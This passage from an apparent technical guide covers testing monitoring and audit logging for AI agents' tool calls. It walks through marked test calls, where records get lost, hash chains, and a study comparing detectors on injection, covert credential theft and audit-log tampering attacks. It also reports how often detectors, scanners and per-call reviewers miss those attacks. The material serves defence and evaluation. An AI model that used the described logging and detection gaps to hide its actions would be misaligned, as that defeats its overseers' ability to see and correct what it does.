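| A tool's definition | Description audit and integrity tests, plus fuzzing if the schema changed |
| A tool's code or dependencies | Fuzzing, saved regression tests and a check that calls still reach the log |
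| The scanner's rules or model | The locked set of planted defects and harmless controls |
| Permissions or credentials | Forbidden calls, calls without a credential and combinations of tools |
| The log format | One call of each type, followed to its record and alert |
| The test environment | Attempted outside connections from every machine |

A new model in the agent doesn't require new fuzzing, because the fuzzing scripts call the server directly.

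The gate should block a release in any of these cases:

- A tool has no approval that matches its current fingerprint.
- An altered tool loads, or a server accepts a forbidden call.
- The audit misses a planted defect that the previous version caught in every run.
- The audit's false positive rate exceeds a limit set in advance.
- A test call leaves no usable record or raises no alert when it should.
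- A required test crashed, didn't run or failed its positive control.

The rule about planted defects compares results defect by defect because, with 60 defect families, one extra miss lowers the overall detection rate by less than two percentage points, which could look like chance.

A supplier could get a series of small, harmless-looking edits through the gate one at a time, producing the gradual drift that Shen and colleagues describe. The reviewer should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one that had a full audit.

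Suppliers make some changes on remote servers, so those changes never pass through the team's own release process. The vendor Speakeasy says its product gathers new evidence about approved servers every day and reopens the review if their permissions, login method or requested credentials have changed. A daily check can miss a change for up to a day, so the fingerprint comparison at each connection is still necessary.

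Teams will sometimes need to release a tool despite a failed test. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some warnings about its training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Each exception should therefore name the failed test, the reason for the release, the person responsible and a second person who agreed to it. It should cover only one fingerprint and expire on a fixed date or when the tool changes, whichever comes first.

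Suppose a new log format drops the `path` field from `read_report` records, and the repair will take a week. The team could allow that version for ten days if the file server keeps its own record of opened files. On the eleventh day, the gate blocks the tool automatically. Renewing the exception should require a new decision with new evidence, because automatic renewal would make the exception permanent.

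## Checking that a suspicious call reaches the log and raises an alert

An operator who receives no alerts can't tell whether nothing suspicious happened or the monitoring failed. Published research offers little guidance. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and counted only three audits and two papers on operating agents. A team therefore has to test its own monitoring by making harmless calls that should raise an alert and following each one until a person responds.

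### The path from a call to a person

Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent call `read_report` with a path outside the reports folder. Seven things have to happen before anyone can respond:

| Stage | Where the tester looks for the call | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software writes a record | The log file on the machine that handled the call | The code that handles refusals has no logging |
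| 2. A collector copies the record to the monitoring system | The collector's queue and error messages | The collector has stopped, or drops records when its queue is full |
| 3. A parser splits the record into named fields | The parsed record | A new log format renames the `path` field |
| 4. The monitoring system stores the record | A search for the call | A setting keeps only a sample of the records |
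| 5. A rule matches the record | The rule's list of matches | The rule recognises only one way of writing a forbidden path |
| 6. The system delivers an alert | The on-call person's phone or queue | The alert goes to a former employee |
| 7. A person acknowledges the alert | The name and time on the alert | Hundreds of false alarms surround it |

One good place to log tool calls is a point they all have to pass through. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposed design for agents on the Kubernetes platform, puts a gateway between agents and tool servers. The gateway logs each call it receives, along with the decision to allow or refuse it and a trace ID that links the record to others from the same task. But it can't log calls that go around it, such as a call to a server running on the agent's own machine.

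OpenTelemetry, the tracing standard that the official Python SDK uses, links records in the same way. Each operation has a trace ID and a reference to the operation that started it, so an investigator can follow a user's request through a sub-agent to a tool. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents give common names to the fields of a tool call, but they don't ensure that a program fills those fields in. Developers often leave out a call's arguments because the arguments may contain private data. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces to save storage, which is enough for finding slow operations but may leave out a call that a security team needs.

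### Marked calls and independent counts

The test has six steps:

1. List the planned calls. For each one, write down whether it should raise an alert and how quickly.
2. Give each call a unique random marker, for example in the name of the file it asks for. Point the forbidden paths at decoy files.
3. Save each marker in the sending script before the call goes out. In a test copy of the tool, save each marker that arrives in a separate file that doesn't pass through the logging system.
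4. Send the calls.
5. After the deadline, search for every marker at every stage, and note the last stage it reached.
6. Compare the results with the two saved lists.

The tester has to count the calls independently of the log. If the total came from the log, a call with no record would be missing from the total too, and coverage would always come out at 100%. The tester needs both the script's list of calls sent and the tool's list of calls received, because some calls never reach the tool. If the script sends 200 calls and the tool receives 180, the log should still contain 200 records, including 20 that show where and why a call stopped.

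Ordinary calls need markers of the same form, so that no rule can flag the suspicious calls by their markers. The team shouldn't set the monitoring system to ignore marked calls, because an attacker who learned the format could use it to hide malicious calls. Many monitoring products combine similar alerts, so 50 forbidden calls in one minute may produce a single alert. The tester can spread the calls out, or count a call as reported only if its marker appears in the alert.

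When a script sends calls straight to the server, they skip the host and the client, which may keep their own logs. To test those logs, the tester can replace the model with a small program that always requests the planned tool call. The rest of the agent then runs normally, with no model that could refuse the request or make different calls.

### Refusals, retries, timeouts and a stopped collector

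A test that uses only successful calls would miss many of the places where records get lost. It should include at least these cases:

| Test call | What the log should contain | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden path that the server refuses | The path and the refusal | Yes |
| A forbidden path that causes an error in the tool | The path and the error, not "success" | Yes |
| A forbidden call that the client sends again after losing the connection | Both attempts under one operation ID | One |
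| A forbidden call that times out | The attempt, and the real outcome if the tool finishes later | Yes |
| A forbidden call by a sub-agent | The sub-agent, the agent that started it and the user | Yes |
| A forbidden call while the collector isn't running | The record, once the collector restarts | Yes, and another about the silent collector |
| An ordinary read of a report | The path and the success | No |

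Refused calls are worth alerting on because a series of them may show that somebody is looking for a call that will be allowed. They are easy to log as successes by mistake, because MCP reports many refusals inside an ordinary result.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested how failures affect the records kept by Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool call may run and saves the decision before answering. Shaw gave every request a unique ID, kept a separate list of the answers that clients received, and compared the list with the saved decisions after crashing, freezing, slowing or disconnecting parts of the system.

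Oathpost leaves some refusals unrecorded by design. Each of its worker processes accepts at most 64 requests at once and rejects any more without saving a record. A tester should send bursts of calls as well as single ones, because an agent caught in a loop or an attacker flooding the service could cause refusals that never appear in the decision log.

When Oathpost doesn't respond, the client either refuses the call or runs it and saves a "gap marker", a note that the call ran without a decision. It runs the call by default, so a team has to change the setting to have such calls refused. Shaw made 17,810 calls through the client library while crashing the database, the decision service or the cache, and every call followed its setting. When the service was slow but still running, 65 calls were recorded twice, because the client had stopped waiting and saved a gap marker while the service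 went on to record a decision. A rule that counts calls would count those 65 twice unless it matched their IDs.

An "allowed" entry in the log doesn't prove that the call ran, because the decision may have reached the client too late or not at all. In Shaw's main experiment, 4,548 decisions (3.6%) arrived after the client's two-second deadline, and another 287 requests got no answer although the service had recorded a decision. During a test, the list kept by the test copy of the tool shows whether the call ran. In normal use, the tool has to record the outcome itself.

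To test the collector, the tester can stop it for half an hour, make several forbidden calls and start it again. All the records may arrive, but a rule that searches only the last ten minutes of activity will miss them, so the tester should check for the alerts as well as the records. The monitoring system should also raise an alert when a source stops sending records, because people don't reliably notice. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A marked test call each day can expose a similar gap in tool monitoring within a day if it takes the affected route.

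The ordinary calls are used to measure false alarms, so they should include harmless reads that resemble forbidden ones, such as reading a report about password policy or a permitted file with a long path. If 300 ordinary calls raise no alert, the false alarm rate could still be 1% by the formula for a clean run. For agents that make 10,000 calls a day, that would be 100 false alarms a day.

### Where 200 test calls get lost

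Suppose a tester makes 200 calls that should all raise an alert:

| Stage reached | Calls | Lost since the previous stage | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call made | 200 | – | – | 100% |
| Record in the log | 190 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| Record has every field the rule needs | 171 | 19 | 90% | 85.5% |
| Rule matches | 160 | 11 | 93.6% | 80% |
| Alert arrives in time | 152 | 8 | 95% | 76% |

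Action coverage is 95%, but end-to-end coverage, the share of calls that lead to a timely alert, is only 76%. Each loss has a different likely repair:

- **10 calls without a record:** Add logging to the code that handled them, or repair the collector if the records exist on the original machine.
- **19 incomplete records:** Compare the original log file with the parsed record. If the field is in the file, repair the parser. If it isn't, change what the software records.
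- **11 complete records that no rule matched:** Extend the rule, for example to cover other ways of writing the same path. Then repeat the ordinary calls, because a broader rule may raise more false alarms.
- **8 late or missing alerts:** Check how often the rule runs, how the system groups alerts and where it sends them.

Incomplete records reduce coverage the most. Repairing only those would raise end-to-end coverage to about 84%. Repairing only the missing records would raise it to 80%, if the ten recovered calls passed the later stages at the same rates as the rest.

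The tester should also count missing records separately for each type of call, because software tends to handle all calls of one type the same way. Suppose the ten calls without a record were the only timeouts in the test. The log would then have missed every timeout and recorded every other call, but the 95% average would not show this pattern. An attacker who could make the tool time out would avoid being logged every time.

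The example test ends when the alert arrives, so it doesn't measure how quickly staff respond. Measuring that requires a smaller test, because staff would learn to ignore alerts if they received 152 practice ones in a day. The team could make ten unannounced calls over a month, tell one manager in advance, and record how long somebody takes to act on each alert.

### How one missing field can defeat a rule

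The terms "action coverage" and "record fidelity" come from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that nobody can hold an agent system to account without records that let an auditor work out what happened.

Record fidelity is an average, so it can be high even when many records lack a field that a rule needs. Suppose `read_report` records should have four fields, and the 19 incomplete records in the example each lack only the path. The log then holds 741 of the 760 required values, so record fidelity is 97.5%, but a rule about forbidden paths can't check 10% of the records. A tester should report the share of complete records for each rule alongside the average.

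Nian and colleagues also consider rules that a program can check against a log, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". The check can find that the agent complied, find that it violated the rule, or be inconclusive. They prove that it is always inconclusive if a field the rule depends on is missing from every relevant record, however many events the log contains. For example, records of `read_report` calls that omit the path can't show whether the agent stayed inside the reports folder.

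The result doesn't cover a field that is missing from only some records. One record with a forbidden path is enough to prove a violation, but proving that the agent always complied requires the path of every call. Another log can sometimes supply the missing value. For example, if the file server records which files it opened and both logs share an operation ID, the investigator can join them. The tester should try this join with a marked call, because the design documents may specify a shared ID that the logs don't contain.

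Lifecycle coverage is how fully a log records the phases of a task, such as retries, approvals and handovers to another agent. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, changes the content and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the log contains only the final email, it looks like a routine message. They measure both the share of phases that the log covers and the total length of the missing ones, since a log that covers 90% of phases might lack a single step or a thousand. One open problem is that when a log contains no approval, the auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Explicit records for the start and end of each phase may resolve this.

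The paper's survey of existing software doesn't measure any of these quantities. It reports 617 findings from the Agent Audit scanner in six open-source agent projects, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from a model. These findings concern security faults rather than gaps in logging, but Nian and colleagues treat them as indirect evidence, arguing that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The link is weak, because a server can fail to check a path and still log it perfectly. The raw count may also be much higher than the number of real faults. In a separate scan of the OpenClaw agent, a later version of the scanner produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 of them as probable false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its plug-ins broad access. That share may not apply to the six projects in the survey.

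Reconstructing events afterwards is a poor substitute for recording them. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. With all the agents' names removed, it attributed only 21% to 24% of the material correctly, though other methods reached at most about 4%. The method can't show whether an agent followed a rule or restore a path that nobody recorded.

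### Why an intact log can be incomplete

An attacker who gains control of a server may try to edit its log. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including the previous record's fingerprint in each new one:

```
fingerprint of record n
    = SHA-256(fingerprint of record n-1, followed by record n)
```

Changing record 50 changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one used for record 51. This protects the log only if somebody keeps a recent fingerprint elsewhere. Otherwise, an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the change. Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they are protected against tampering: none, append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed. Signed records let an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it.

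None of these protections proves that the log is complete. A hash chain can't reveal a call that nobody recorded, and if the newest records disappear, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Shaw demonstrated the second problem by changing one database setting so that the database confirmed each record before saving it to disk. In all five runs, the database crashed and lost decisions that clients had already received. It lost seven in total, and every chain still passed verification.

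With the safe setting, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. The runs with the weakened setting served as a positive control. Counting runs is safer than counting requests, because requests in one run share the same crash. By that count, the upper limit on the share of runs with a loss is about 4%. Shaw tested everything on one laptop and didn't test power loss, which can destroy data that the database has reported as saved.

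A tester can repeat the demonstration on any log by making 20 marked calls, immediately crashing the logging service, restarting it and searching for the markers. If some are missing but the log still passes its integrity check, the team needs safer storage settings or a second count. A simple way to keep a second count is to send the latest record number and fingerprint to another system every minute. If the log later ends before that number, it has lost records. This still leaves up to a minute of calls unprotected, and it doesn't help with calls that never received a number.

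Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a stronger link between records. In their design for groups of robots and software agents, every message lists the earlier messages that prompted it. If somebody deletes a message that later ones refer to, the references show that it is missing. The method works only for communication through the recorded channel. If one agent leaves an instruction in a shared file and another reads it, the log contains no message for that instruction.

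Safe recording costs time, and published figures for that cost vary enormously:

| Source | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | Time that a pre-execution check adds to a call | Median 8.3 ms, with 95% of calls under 14.7 ms and 99% under 23.1 ms |
| Shaw | Decisions per second for one customer, with 99% answered within half a second | Median 58.5 |
| *Governed MCP* | Time to add one record to a hash chain | 0.73 microseconds |

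The figures in *Auditable Agents* come from 1,000 calls through Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that members of the same team built. The figures cover scanning the arguments and applying the rules, but the paper's list of components doesn't include waiting for the record to reach the disk. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a control built into an operating system, and its figure is too small to include a normal write to disk. Waiting for the disk is often the slow part. Shaw cites a prototype by Beshane that handled about 27,000 requests a second when it held records in memory, but only 242 when it saved each one to disk first. In Shaw's own system, saving the record took about 45% of the time the server spent on a decision.

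A delay of several milliseconds hardly matters when an agent's model takes seconds to respond. The limit on decisions per second matters more to a company that runs hundreds of agents, because all decisions for one customer are added to the same chain, one at a time. Four customers with separate chains together completed about three times as many decisions as one customer.

### Simulated events and real test calls

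A quicker test is to write a log entry describing a forbidden call and feed it to the monitoring system. If an alert appears, the rule works for that entry. But nobody made the call, so the test can't show whether the real software would have recorded it, or with which fields. In the 200-call example, this method would have missed the ten calls without a record, and probably also the 19 incomplete records, since testers tend to write complete ones.

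Commercial products now automate such tests. Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes a feature that generates artificial events, labels them as simulated and sends them through the live monitoring system. The guide presents this as a test of the whole process from parsing to alerting, but the events arrive already in Google's standard format, and the product checks the parsing of raw logs separately, while it generates them. It also keeps simulated detections out of cases, automated responses and the dashboards where analysts sort alerts, which spares analysts from false alarms but leaves those steps untested.

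Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* treats a result with no matches as a sign that no existing rule covers the attack. According to the event simulation guide, the same result can also occur because the events' timestamps fall outside a one-hour window. The tester should therefore include an event that a working rule is known to match, as a positive control.

Adversary emulation means carrying out a harmless version of an attack on a real machine. Atomic Red Team is an open library of small tests that each imitate one technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) adapted several of these tests and ran them on isolated Linux machines and cloud services, where ordinary monitoring software recorded the activity. Because the test produces real activity, it can expose a missing record, which a simulated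 event can't.

A team can build the same kind of library for its agent tools, with one small test for each suspicious action. For `read_report`, one test might request a decoy file outside the folder, and another might read a permitted report and then email it to an outside test address. The team can still use simulated events to try many variations of a rule quickly, then make real calls to confirm that the software produces the records the rule depends on.

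Chakraborty and colleagues built their collection to measure how well AI models write detection rules. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.64 out of 1, including partial credit for intermediate steps such as finding the right reports. Newer models may do better, but a rule drafted by a model still needs the same test calls as one written by a person. Google's product drafts rules but leaves the user to review and install them.

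### Stored records and outside reviews

A record helps during an incident only if a person or a program examines it in time. Anthropic had stored transcripts of the break-ins described in the previous section, but nobody discovered the fourth, from January 2026, until August. Nian and colleagues define detection delay as the time until the log contains enough information to establish a violation. If the January transcript showed the break-in, the delay by that definition was close to zero, even though nobody found it for about seven months. A team should therefore measure the time until a person acknowledges the alert.

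Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is a useful check, but with so few known cases, the search could still miss up to about half of such incidents. Planting marked examples among the transcripts would have given a better estimate of how many it misses.

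Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates monitoring that reads records after the fact from measures that block an action. The evaluation organisation METR assessed Anthropic's safety claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. The reviewers attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

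Jurkovic and colleagues based this judgement only on the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They did not send test actions through the monitoring system, so the review gives no coverage figure. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but according to METR it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A company could give outside reviewers firmer evidence by letting them choose the test calls and reporting how many reached each stage.

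## Experiments on which records reveal an attack

Even a timely alert can be useless if ordinary work also triggers it. Whether a rule or model can tell an attack from ordinary work depends partly on what the records contain, so researchers have begun to compare different kinds of records on the same attacks.

### Application records and system records

Application records come from the agent's own software and contain the tool descriptions, the user's prompt, the model's messages and each tool call with its result. System records come from the operating system and show the files a process opened, the programs it started and the network addresses it contacted.

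Suppose somebody alters the code of `read_report` so that it copies every report into a hidden log. The application records show a permitted path and a correct reply, while the system records show the server writing to a second file. Now suppose the code is unaltered, but a report contains a false reference that the agent repeats to the user. The server opens only the permitted file, so the system records look normal, and only the application records contain the false text.

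*AgentSight* (2025) describes the same gap, in which application tracing misses actions outside the agent's own process and system tracing lacks the context to tell a harmless task from a malicious one. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), application records may omit what happens inside agent-written scripts, compiled programs and child processes not set up for tracing.

Linking the two kinds of record is also difficult. *AgentLoupe* (2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a scheduled job. AgentSight's software can't link the job's later network connection to the exchange with the model that led to it. An operator also needs access to the machine where the tool runs, so if a supplier hosts `read_report`, the operator has only application records.

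### The ACE experiment

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much each kind of record reveals. They built Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), a collection of 4,047 sessions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out one task through Claude Code in a fresh container. For each session, they saved the tool list, the transcript and the system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system. A session produced about 3,500 system events on average. Because each session had its own container, the researchers could match every event to its session, but not to a specific tool call.

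The sessions cover 17 threat models, each of which pairs a way of reaching the agent with a harmful action. The attacks came through altered copies of 31 real MCP servers, poisoned files, web pages and memory files, or a malicious request from the user. In three threat models the agent declined the harmful action every time, so the successful attacks all come from the other 14. King and colleagues sorted these attacks into 12 types and seven families.

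A session counted as malicious only if a check written for that attack found its effect in the records, and 1,358 sessions met this condition. Another 2,293 counted as negative, including 1,002 in which an attack was planted but the agent never used the affected tool. The researchers left out 396 sessions in which the agent used the affected tool but the check found no effect.

Ten detectors, each either trained or prompted for the task, then scored whole sessions after they ended. Four of them, two based on decision trees and two pretrained models for tables, received up to 86 numbers per session, such as the count of opened files or the length of the tool descriptions. The other six were language models, which received the tool list and transcript as text, a short summary of the system calls, or both.

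The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious session a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the first test, every attack type appeared in both the training data and the test data. All ten detectors did best with both kinds of record, scoring between 0.83 and 0.99. In the second test, the researchers held back one attack family at a time, so each detector faced attacks of a kind it had not seen:

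| Detector | Application records | System records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
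| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Every detector did better with system records than with application records. Application records looked much more useful in tests on familiar attacks, where XGBoost scored 0.922 using them alone, compared with 0.703 on held-out attacks. A team that tests its monitoring only on the attacks it used to write the rules would probably see a similar drop on new attacks.

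### Results by attack type

The averages hide large differences between attacks. The next table gives the mean score of the ten detectors on familiar attacks, for seven of the 12 types:

| Attack type | Application records | System records | Both | Malicious sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert data theft through logging | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 244 |
| Tampering with the audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 | 11 |
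| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 | 227 |
| Writing files on injected instructions | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 162 |
| Injection in tool metadata | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 | 113 |
| Injected retrieval references | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 | 53 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 | 29 |

The covert theft resembles the altered `read_report`. The tool reads a credential and writes it to a log. Neither step appears in the transcript, so detectors given only application records did little better than guessing. Injected retrieval references work by changing text, which requires no unusual system calls.

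Some of these figures rest on very few cases. Only 11 sessions involved tampering with the audit log, so the score of 0.932 for system records is a rough estimate. The two main contrasts are more reliable because they draw on 244 sessions of covert theft and 53 of injected references.

### When combining records helped

Adding system records to application records improved all ten detectors on held-out attacks, and the 95% interval for each improvement was above zero. Adding application records to system records clearly helped only four detectors (AdaBoost, XGBoost, TabPFN and Qwen3-80B) and clearly hurt Llama-3.1-8B, whose score fell from 0.922 to 0.791. For the other five, the interval for the change included zero.

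King and colleagues suggest that Llama learned too much from details of the application text in its training data. They trained each version of the model only once, so chance differences in training may also have contributed. In either case, sending every available record to a detector can make it worse, so a team should compare a detector that uses all the sources with detectors that each use only one.

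The language models also needed attack descriptions and examples. Without either, the three larger Qwen models scored only 0.50 to 0.52 on held-out attacks when given both kinds of record. With descriptions and 14 labelled sessions, they scored 0.72 to 0.83.

Totals for a session were more useful than the exact order of events. Four detectors that read the raw stream of system calls averaged 0.52 to 0.58 on held-out attacks, while a small language model trained on session summaries reached 0.84. Still, the totals for malicious and harmless sessions overlapped heavily, and the median session of each kind started seven programs. They differed at the extremes, where the most active 1% of harmless sessions started at least 63 programs and the most active 1% of malicious ones started at least 23,453.

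### Two ready-made tools

King and colleagues also tested two tools that a security team could install today. The first was Cisco's MCP Scanner, which they ran with its pattern rules but without its optional model. It checks the tool list, so they tested it only on 1,871 sessions from the part of ACE that used altered MCP servers. It flagged 15.9% of the 731 malicious sessions and 16.3% of the other 1,140.

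Two features of the test put the scanner at a disadvantage. Of the 82 malicious server designs, 52 changed the code but not the tool list, so a review of the list could have recognised at most 30. Some negative sessions also contained an altered tool that the agent never used. If the scanner correctly flagged a poisoned description in one of those sessions, the study counted a false alarm. The low detection rate is still consistent with the skill audits, in which scanners without a model missed most injections written as ordinary instructions.

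The second tool was Falco, an open-source program that compares system calls with a set of rules. King and colleagues adapted the default rules that suited their recordings. At least one rule fired in every session, harmful or not. The number of different rules that fired barely distinguished harmful sessions from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.565 on familiar attacks and 0.572 on held-out ones.

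The default rules are designed for a long-running server, where programs rarely start a shell, open a file that looks sensitive or write a hidden temporary file. Claude Code does all three in its normal work. The rule about sensitive files fired in 100% of both harmless and malicious sessions, and the rule about shells fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones.

### Why "did an alert fire?" is too weak a test

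Suppose a team installs these default rules, makes 200 suspicious calls and checks whether each one triggers an alert on the on-call person's phone. If every record arrives, all 200 calls raise an alert, and end-to-end coverage is 100%. The rules would pass this test even though they can't distinguish an attack from normal activity.

A better measure is the factor from the earlier odds calculation, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. For the rule about sensitive files, this factor is 1, so an alert doesn't help the on-call person judge whether a session is malicious. A rule about connections to unusual network ports fired in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of harmless ones, a factor of about 3. A team that looked only at how often each rule fires might keep the file rule and delete the port rule.

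A tester can find such rules by running each task twice, with and without the suspicious action. An alert counts as a detection only if it appears in the run with the action and not in the other. The alert should also point to the record of the suspicious action. If `read_report` opens the marker file and the only alert is for the agent starting a shell, the investigator has no reason to look at the file.

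On the sessions with altered MCP servers, XGBoost with both kinds of record caught 92.2% of malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. At these rates, if 20 in 10,000 sessions were malicious, about 95% of its alarms would be false. The attacks were familiar, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

Rules written for human intruders cause similar problems on real machines. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines alerts from the company's own security software on Windows. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, in a week of data from June 2026, coding agents decrypted browser credentials, listed stored Windows credentials and wrote to the startup folder during ordinary work. A team could exempt its agents from these rules, but it would then get no alert if an injected instruction made an agent do the same things.

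Falco's developers offer Prempti, a separate, experimental tool for coding agents with rules written for tool calls. In *Introducing Prempti*, Grasso recommends running it for a few sessions without blocking anything and tuning the rules to what the agent normally does. Prempti checks the calls the agent declares, so it can check the command that starts a program but not what the program then does. King and colleagues did not test Prempti.

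### How far the ACE scores can be trusted

The way King and colleagues labelled the sessions may favour system records. Of their 141 attack designs, 70 counted as successful only if the system records showed the effect, and 57 used at least one sign in the application records. The other 14 left no sign in either, so the study can't show how well detectors find such attacks. To check for bias, the researchers looked only at 239 malicious sessions whose effect appeared in the application records, sometimes in the system records too. On held-out attacks, the fine-tuned models and the two pretrained models for tables still did better with system records. On familiar attacks, the two tree-based detectors did better with application records.

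The researchers also tried broader definitions of a malicious session on the seven trained detectors. Including sessions in which the agent used the affected tool without a visible effect changed the held-out scores by at most 0.045. Including those in which the agent never used the tool lowered the scores by 0.08 to 0.18. This drop is reasonable for detectors based on behaviour, because nothing harmful had happened yet in those sessions. Description audits and integrity checks are the appropriate controls for finding a poisoned tool that the agent hasn't used.

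Llama's score of 0.922 depended partly on specific addresses and file paths. When King and colleagues replaced these with placeholders and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759. For safety, the simulated thefts sent data to addresses reserved for documentation, and the model may have learned to recognise these addresses, which a real attacker wouldn't use. XGBoost received only counts and still scored 0.750 with system records, so some of the signal doesn't depend on addresses or paths.

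All the main data came from one model in one agent program. The researchers therefore recorded 592 more sessions with a different model, Mistral's Devstral 2, in a simple program of their own. They gave each detector examples of the same attack family from ACE and tested one detector of each kind:

| Detector | Records | AUROC with the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | System | 0.849 |
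| XGBoost | Both | 0.842 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.662 |

TabPFN did badly because it relied on the number of temporary files. Claude Code creates such files in every session, but the second program created none in 57% of its sessions. A team that changes its agent software should therefore test its alerts again, even if the tools stay the same. Qwen's nearly perfect score comes from only 13 attack designs and may not hold for others.

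A team could also record a smaller set of paired sessions with its own agent and tools. Model fees for all 4,047 ACE sessions were about $164, but training and testing the detectors cost considerably more.

### Reviewers that judge individual tool calls

The ACE detectors score a session after it has ended, so they can't stop an attack. Other researchers have tested reviewers that use application records to judge each action before it happens.

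*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex with a harmless run of the same task. In one attack, a tool's reply falsely stated that an earlier refund had never arrived, and the agent paid it again. The pairs contain 3,112 messages and tool calls that could have an outside or lasting effect, and the researchers labelled 1,140 of these as steps in an attack.

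Their reviewer splits a pending action into parts, such as the amount and the recipient, and traces which text supplied each value and which text led the agent to choose it. It blocks the action if two conditions hold: text an attacker could have written changed an important part without support from the user's task, and that text either improperly directed the agent or contradicted other evidence. Blocking every action influenced by such text would have stopped 84% to 100% of the harmless actions, because ordinary tasks also depend on files and tool replies.

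*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a more restrictive approach. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model uses the user's request to list the tools the task should need, limits on their arguments and any order the calls must follow. Ordinary code then checks each call against this plan. In recorded runs of an older GPT-4o agent on 76 test tasks, the check reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged 40% of harmless tasks.

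The results of the two studies use different units:

| Reviewer | Attacks caught | Harmless work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% of attack steps | 6–8% of harmless actions |
| Liu and colleagues, with GPT-5.5 | 68–89% of attack steps | 14–22% of harmless actions |
| Shavit, all checks | About 93% of successful attacks | 40% of harmless tasks |
| Shavit, without ordering rules or checks on local reading | About 91% of successful attacks | 25% of harmless tasks |

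A low false-alarm rate per action can still disrupt many tasks. Liu and colleagues found that, with Sonnet 5, their reviewer would have interrupted 5% to 7% of the harmless runs that changed something and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all harmless runs.

Shavit's less strict version allows calls that only read the user's own data, because most attacks do their damage when the agent later writes or sends something. This version would let `read_report` open a forbidden file without a check, so the server would still have to enforce the folder rule. Sending the remaining flagged calls to a second model reduced the share of harmless tasks with a flagged call from 27.6% to 21.1% in one set of plans. The second model removed none of the 226 flags on harmful calls, but it added about 3.6 seconds to each review.

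Neither study shows how many attacks a reviewer would stop in practice. Both replayed recorded runs, so a blocked agent had no chance to try something else, and neither tested attacks aimed at the reviewer. Shavit also ran a live test with a newer agent, GPT-5.2, but the agent ignored the injected instructions in all 20 attacked runs, so the reviewer had nothing to prevent.

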